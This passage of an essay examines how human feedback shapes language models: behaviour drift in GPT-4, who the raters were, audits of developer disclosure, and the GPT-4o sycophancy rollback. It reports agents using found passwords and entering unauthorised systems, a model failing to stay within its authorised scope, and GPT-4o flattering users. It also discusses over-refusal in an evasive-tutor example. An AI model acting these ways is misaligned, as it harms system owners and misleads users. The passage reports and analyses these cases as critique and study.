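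The programming results had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. When the researchers removed the extra text, the June version's share was 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version. The June version was better at programming but worse at following the instruction to write only code, and the extra text could still break a customer's software.

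*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour, since a model may be able to do something but not do it in response to a particular prompt. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence of lost capabilities, and that slightly different prompts could bring the capabilities out. This is a strong objection to the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable. It is a much weaker objection to the results on sensitive questions, because safety depends on behaviour, and a model's ability to refuse protects users only when it does refuse.

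Some of the change between versions is chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. When Chen and colleagues ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the March version's answers differed between runs, and 7.0% of the June version's did. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, so chance can't account for most of the difference.

Similar changes have appeared in newer models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also criticises such studies for not stating how small a change their measurements can detect. Even so, a safety test applies only to the version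 tested, and the name a customer uses may not show that the version has changed.

### When models act

The tests of over-refusal and safe completions evaluate text, but an agent can also do harm through its actions. A request to fix a program is harmless, and refusing it would be pointless. But while doing the work, the agent may use a password it found or enter a system it has no permission to use, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. For an agent, harmlessness therefore includes staying within its authorised scope, meaning the systems it is allowed to use and the actions it is allowed to take.

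On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Safe completions only partly address this kind of failure. Judging the model's output rather than the user's request still makes sense, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, and each can look reasonable until someone checks it against the agent's permissions. A chatbot can leave a dangerous detail out of its answer, but OpenAI had no equivalent way to make Astra safe enough for the public.

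## Whose judgement was trained into the models

People often describe an aligned model as one that shares human values, but critics say it follows a company's product policy, because the company decides what raters should reward and which requests the model should refuse. Human values and company policy often agree. For example, most people and companies would say that a chatbot shouldn't help someone build a bomb. But they can differ on whether a chatbot should take sides in politics or tell a paying user that their business plan is hopeless. It matters who answers such questions, because the model is trained on their answers.

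### The contractors behind InstructGPT

OpenAI found its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. It wanted people who would notice offensive or upsetting material, so it tested applicants. Applicants flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and OpenAI measured how often they agreed with its own researchers. The researchers also graded applicants' written replies to delicate prompts out of 7. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on the sensitive passages and 6 out of 7 for the replies. OpenAI couldn't legally choose people by demographic group, so it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

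This was a sensible way to find careful raters, but it favoured people whose judgements already matched the researchers'. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. For the final evaluation, they told contractors to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. That question works well for judging service, but it is less useful for moral issues on which people disagree.

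Only 19 contractors answered OpenAI's survey about their backgrounds. Of these, 53% gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian and 32% as white. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a degree. Each person accounts for about 5 percentage points, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the makeup of the team. In a second survey, 17 of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair and nobody disagreed, though unhappy contractors may have been less likely to reply.

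OpenAI also hired a second group of contractors, who didn't take the screening test. This group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with about 73% for the contractors who produced the training data, so the test doesn't seem to have made contractors agree more often.

A little arithmetic shows what 73% agreement can mean. If a share p of contractors prefers one of two answers, two contractors picked at random agree with probability

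p² + (1 − p)²

This equals about 0.73 when p is 0.84. If contractors split 84 to 16 on every comparison, a reward model that always matched the majority would differ from about one contractor in six. But they would probably have agreed almost unanimously on some comparisons and split almost evenly on others. OpenAI usually couldn't tell these apart, because to save money it had only one contractor judge most comparisons.

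Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" rather than to any broader notion of human values. They didn't claim that this was the right group. They also thought that when a text mainly affects a minority group, that group's views might deserve more weight than an average gives them.

### Customers wrote the prompts

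OpenAI's customers also had some influence, because their prompts helped determine which tasks the model was trained on. The InstructGPT paper lists "customer" as the source of most of the reward model's data in its table of dataset sizes, but this refers only to who wrote the prompts. Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 training prompts (80%), and contractors wrote the rest. Contractors ranked the answers to all of them and so decided what counted as a good answer, usually without knowing where the customer would use it.

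The customers weren't typical of the public either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the list towards people in the employees' networks. What customers want can also differ from what the users of their products want. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible.

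### Labelling toxic text in Kenya

Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had also relied on workers in Kenya employed by Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in detail. Workers sorted the passages into categories, and OpenAI used the labels to build a tool for detecting toxic text. Four workers told Time that the job had scarred them mentally.

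OpenAI replied that classifying harmful text was necessary to reduce violent and sexual content in training data. It said that it took contractors' wellbeing seriously, and that Sama was responsible for their pay and mental health support. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, which Sama said also had to cover its other costs. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

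These workers had a different role from InstructGPT's contractors. They applied categories that OpenAI had chosen, and Time didn't report that they ranked a chatbot's answers. Their labels helped determine what a filter would block, but they had little say in the standards they applied. Time's report is therefore stronger evidence about who bore the burden of making ChatGPT less toxic than about whose values the model learned.

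### Google's raters

In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that contractors at Appen and Accenture were rating Bard's answers for as little as $14 an hour. They judged answers on subjects from medicine doses to state laws, sometimes with only three minutes per task. Under Google's guidelines, they didn't need to check facts rigorously when judging helpfulness. Google said that it tested its products extensively and that ratings were only one of the ways it improved accuracy.

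Later reports described similar problems with Gemini. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that raters working through GlobalLogic, another contractor, could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise. Under new instructions, they had to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know. In September 2025, raters told the Guardian they worked under tight deadlines, and one said the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15.

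Google told TechCrunch that raters also judge style and format, which don't require specialist knowledge. It told both outlets that the ratings don't directly affect its models and are one of many measures of how well its systems work. But Google's reports on Gemini describe training reward models on human preferences, so some raters' judgements shape the model. The raters in the news reports may have done only evaluation, but Google hasn't published enough about who does which job for outsiders to tell.

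Raters' pay and deadlines affect the model as well as the workers. A rater with three minutes to judge an answer about a medicine can see whether it is clear and polite, but may not have time to check whether the dose is right. A reward model trained on such ratings will learn more about tone than about accuracy.

### Ten questions for the developers

These reports depended on workers who were willing to talk, whereas *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined what the companies themselves had published. Chalkidis looked for answers to ten questions in the papers, technical reports and model cards for six families of models, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The table summarises his findings for those three, with a correction to the sources of OpenAI's data.

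| Question | OpenAI | Google (Gemini) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the objectives? | Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness | Creativity, factuality and safety | Helpfulness and safety |
| Who chose them? | The researchers, on the company's behalf | Unclear, though Google names teams that review its models | Not stated |
| Which comes first in a conflict? | Stated for InstructGPT only | A "particular focus on safety", with no method | Safety, for people writing answers to risky prompts |
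| How did people give feedback? | They ranked 4 to 9 answers and labelled faults | They compared answers, with few details | They chose between two answers and later edited some |
| How did the company select and train them? | Detailed for InstructGPT, nothing later | General statements about diversity and good practice | Tests for people who wrote answers, but no demographics |
| Where did the prompts come from? | Customers and contractors | Chosen to cover safety policies and uses | The annotators, for Llama 2 |
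| Did the company filter the data? | It removed duplicates, personal details and long prompts | Not stated | It removed pairs of similar answers, for Llama 3 |
| How much data was there? | Figures for InstructGPT only | Not stated | About 1.4 million comparisons, for Llama 2 |
| How did training use it? | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Reward model | Reward models, then DPO for Llama 3 |
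| Is the data public? | No | No | No |

Chalkidis graded the answers from 0, for no information, to 4, for a complete answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave good information about their early models but disclosed much less about later ones or stopped. Google never disclosed as much as the other three had at first. He thought secrecy was only part of the reason. The companies had also shifted their focus to reasoning and other new abilities, may have had little new to say about human feedback, and were using more data written by models.

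He also found that, apart from Anthropic and Alibaba, the companies don't claim in these documents to have captured human values. The dispute is therefore partly about a claim that OpenAI, Google and Meta seldom make in their technical reports, though the word "alignment" can suggest it.

He concluded that the field is "almost stuck in the same place" as when Askell and colleagues proposed "helpful, honest and harmless" four years earlier. The companies had added concerns such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, which he counted under harmlessness, and flattery, which he counted under honesty. His conclusion is convincing as a description of the field's vocabulary, but it is hard to disprove as a claim about practice because such broad words can cover almost any new rule.

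An audit of documents also can't detect work that a company didn't publish, so a grade of 0 may mean that nobody considered the question or that a team spent a year on it. Chalkidis acknowledged that the record was probably very incomplete. His list of OpenAI's main documents leaves out the public Model Spec, which says whose instructions take priority. He was also unsure how OpenAI had collected preferences from its customers, but the customers had supplied only prompts.

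### Objections to the formula

In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) accept that human feedback has improved language models, but object to treating it as a way of making AI ethical or safe. They argue that developers left "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" vague and let raters decide what the words meant, although Askell and colleagues had said that those who deploy a model must take responsibility for how they define alignment.

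Even a more diverse group of raters might not solve this. Raters are paid, so they have a reason to choose the answer they think their employer wants. If a Filipino contractor expects an American company to prefer a certain answer, the data will record that guess. Values also change, while a finished model keeps the judgements people made when the data was collected.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also object to how developers measure harm. A rater who picks the less harmful of two answers may still be rewarding a harmful one. Many harms depend on who uses an answer and where, which a rater can't see from a single exchange. OpenAI had met the same difficulty when it stopped asking labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful".

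Their criticism of honesty goes too far in one respect. They argue that language models can't express real uncertainty because the models have no access to their own workings, so "I'm not sure" is just a likely phrase. A model can learn to sound humble, but the base version of GPT-4 gave well-calibrated probabilities on exam questions, so a model can contain useful information about when it is likely to be wrong. The difficulty is getting its words to match that information.

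They are more persuasive about how training for helpfulness can mislead people. Natural, friendly answers with phrases such as "I'm sorry" may suggest that the model has feelings. Users may then trust it too much or treat it as a confidant. Developers choose to reward this style, though they may not intend these effects.

The largest concern is that a few companies, most of them American, could spread one set of values and one way of speaking around the world. Chalkidis cites a 2023 study led by Shibani Santurkar, which found that models trained with human feedback tended to reflect the opinions of liberal, educated and well-paid Americans, while base models were closer to people with lower incomes and moderate views. But the study compared models only with groups of Americans, so it can't show whether they resemble Americans more than, say, Filipinos. It also doesn't show whether the raters,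 the instructions or the other training data caused this tendency.

### Setting priorities by context

Huang and colleagues defend the three words. They compare the words to ideals such as autonomy or respect, which are also vague but still useful, and they argue that detailed documents like OpenAI's Model Spec put the words into practice without replacing them. They think a rule is still needed for which of the three comes first, and that it should depend on the task, the users and the risk.

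They put harmlessness first for young students and helpfulness first for creative writing, where harmlessness sets the outer limits. Priorities can also change during a task. A financial adviser might start by helping a client explore options, then focus on being honest about risk when the client is about to invest.

In its strict form, their rule chooses the model that scores best on the first priority and uses the second only to break a tie. Suppose a school is choosing between two AI tutors, with harmlessness as the first priority and helpfulness as the second. When a child asks whether any astronauts have died, one tutor gently explains the Apollo 1 fire and the other changes the subject. In this invented example, the tutor that explains scores 0.90 for both harmlessness and helpfulness, while the evasive one scores 0.95 for harmlessness and 0.30 for helpfulness. The strict rule picks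 the evasive tutor because it scores 0.05 higher for harmlessness.

Huang and colleagues also offer a looser version, in which any model close enough to the best on the first priority remains eligible. If "close enough" means within 0.1, both tutors qualify and the more helpful one is chosen. Another option is to weight each criterion. Their example for young students is 0.8 for harmlessness, 0.2 for helpfulness and 0 for honesty. The tutor who answers would score 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.90, and the evasive one 0.82.

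The weight of 0 for honesty is a strange choice for a school, since a tutor could teach false history without losing a point. It was only an illustration, but it shows that context alone doesn't determine the weights. A developer, a school or a government still has to choose them. Huang and colleagues accept that nobody can yet measure the trade-offs precisely, and that it is uncertain whether developers can reliably build human values into a model at all. Their proposal makes the choice visible, because they want developers to record the context, priorities, test results and risks for each use.

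### Asking the public

The companies have tried consulting people outside the industry. In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. Some funded teams found that people's views changed often, even from day to day, which makes it hard to know when a consultation is finished.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries, who ranked answers to prompts on which people's values differ. OpenAI found that their rankings mostly agreed with its Model Spec. Where they didn't, it changed some passages and declined or postponed other changes. It also published the data. This partly answers Chalkidis, who wrote that no major developer had put such ideas into practice. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on, and changes to the document don't show how much the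 models changed.

Meta held a forum on chatbots in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. More than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed questions such as how human a chatbot should seem. Most accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. Chalkidis found nothing in Meta's documents about who chose Llama's objectives, so readers can't trace any effect the forum had on training.

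In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers published a study of a language model that reads a group's opinions and drafts a statement the group's members can support. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This method could help people find common ground on rules for AI, but the study tested it on British political questions, not on how Gemini should behave. Chalkidis objects that such systems give a machine the deliberation that people should do themselves.

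Anthropic went further than these three by training a model on principles that about 1,000 American adults helped write. Chalkidis reports that this model showed less social bias on many measures and was more willing to discuss contentious topics than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles.

### When users liked the wrong thing

A company can also learn from its users without consulting them, by counting their thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI tried this in an update to GPT-4o, which it released to ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI said the model had started to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

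OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight given to each affects how the models behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A simple example shows how a small change could do this. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on expected thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the frank answer wins. If the thumbs-up signal makes up 30% of the total, the frank answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and the flattering one gets 0.69. (OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.)

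The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it went ahead with the release. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even when its test results were good.

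Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues describe flattery as what happens when developers push helpfulness too far, and cite research in which people preferred answers that matched their own views over correct ones. The GPT-4o episode supports them. It also complicates the idea that giving more people a say in a model's training would make it better aligned. ChatGPT's users are a far larger and more varied group than 40 contractors, yet adding their approval to the training made the model worse, and many of them complained once they saw how it behaved. A thumbs-up records what people reward in the moment, which can differ from what they want when they think about it.

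### What disclosure would settle the dispute

The companies could settle much of this by publishing information they already have. This includes the full instructions for human raters and automated graders, and how much each reward signal counts. It also includes how many raters they use, where the raters live, what they are paid and how much time they get. Individual judgements, with anything that could identify the rater removed, would be more useful than averages because they would show where groups of people disagree. A record of who chose each objective would show whether public input had changed anything.

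Researchers could then look for questions on which the public and the company's policy disagree. They would survey people in several countries, giving them time to think, and collect pairs of answers in which one fits the policy and most people prefer the other. The company's reward model would score both. If it regularly gave the policy answer the higher score, "aligned" would mean aligned with the product. If it regularly scored the public's choice higher, the larger claim would have some support, at least for the countries in the sample.

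OpenAI's survey data provides part of what this test needs, but outsiders don't have the reward model. A company may have good reasons to keep it private, since an attacker could use it to search for answers that the training fails to prevent. An independent auditor could still run the test and publish only the results. Until then, the best evidence is what the companies have said about their methods, and it supports the critics. OpenAI's researchers chose the contractors, wrote their instructions and settled the difficult cases, and later the company decided which of the public's suggestions to accept.
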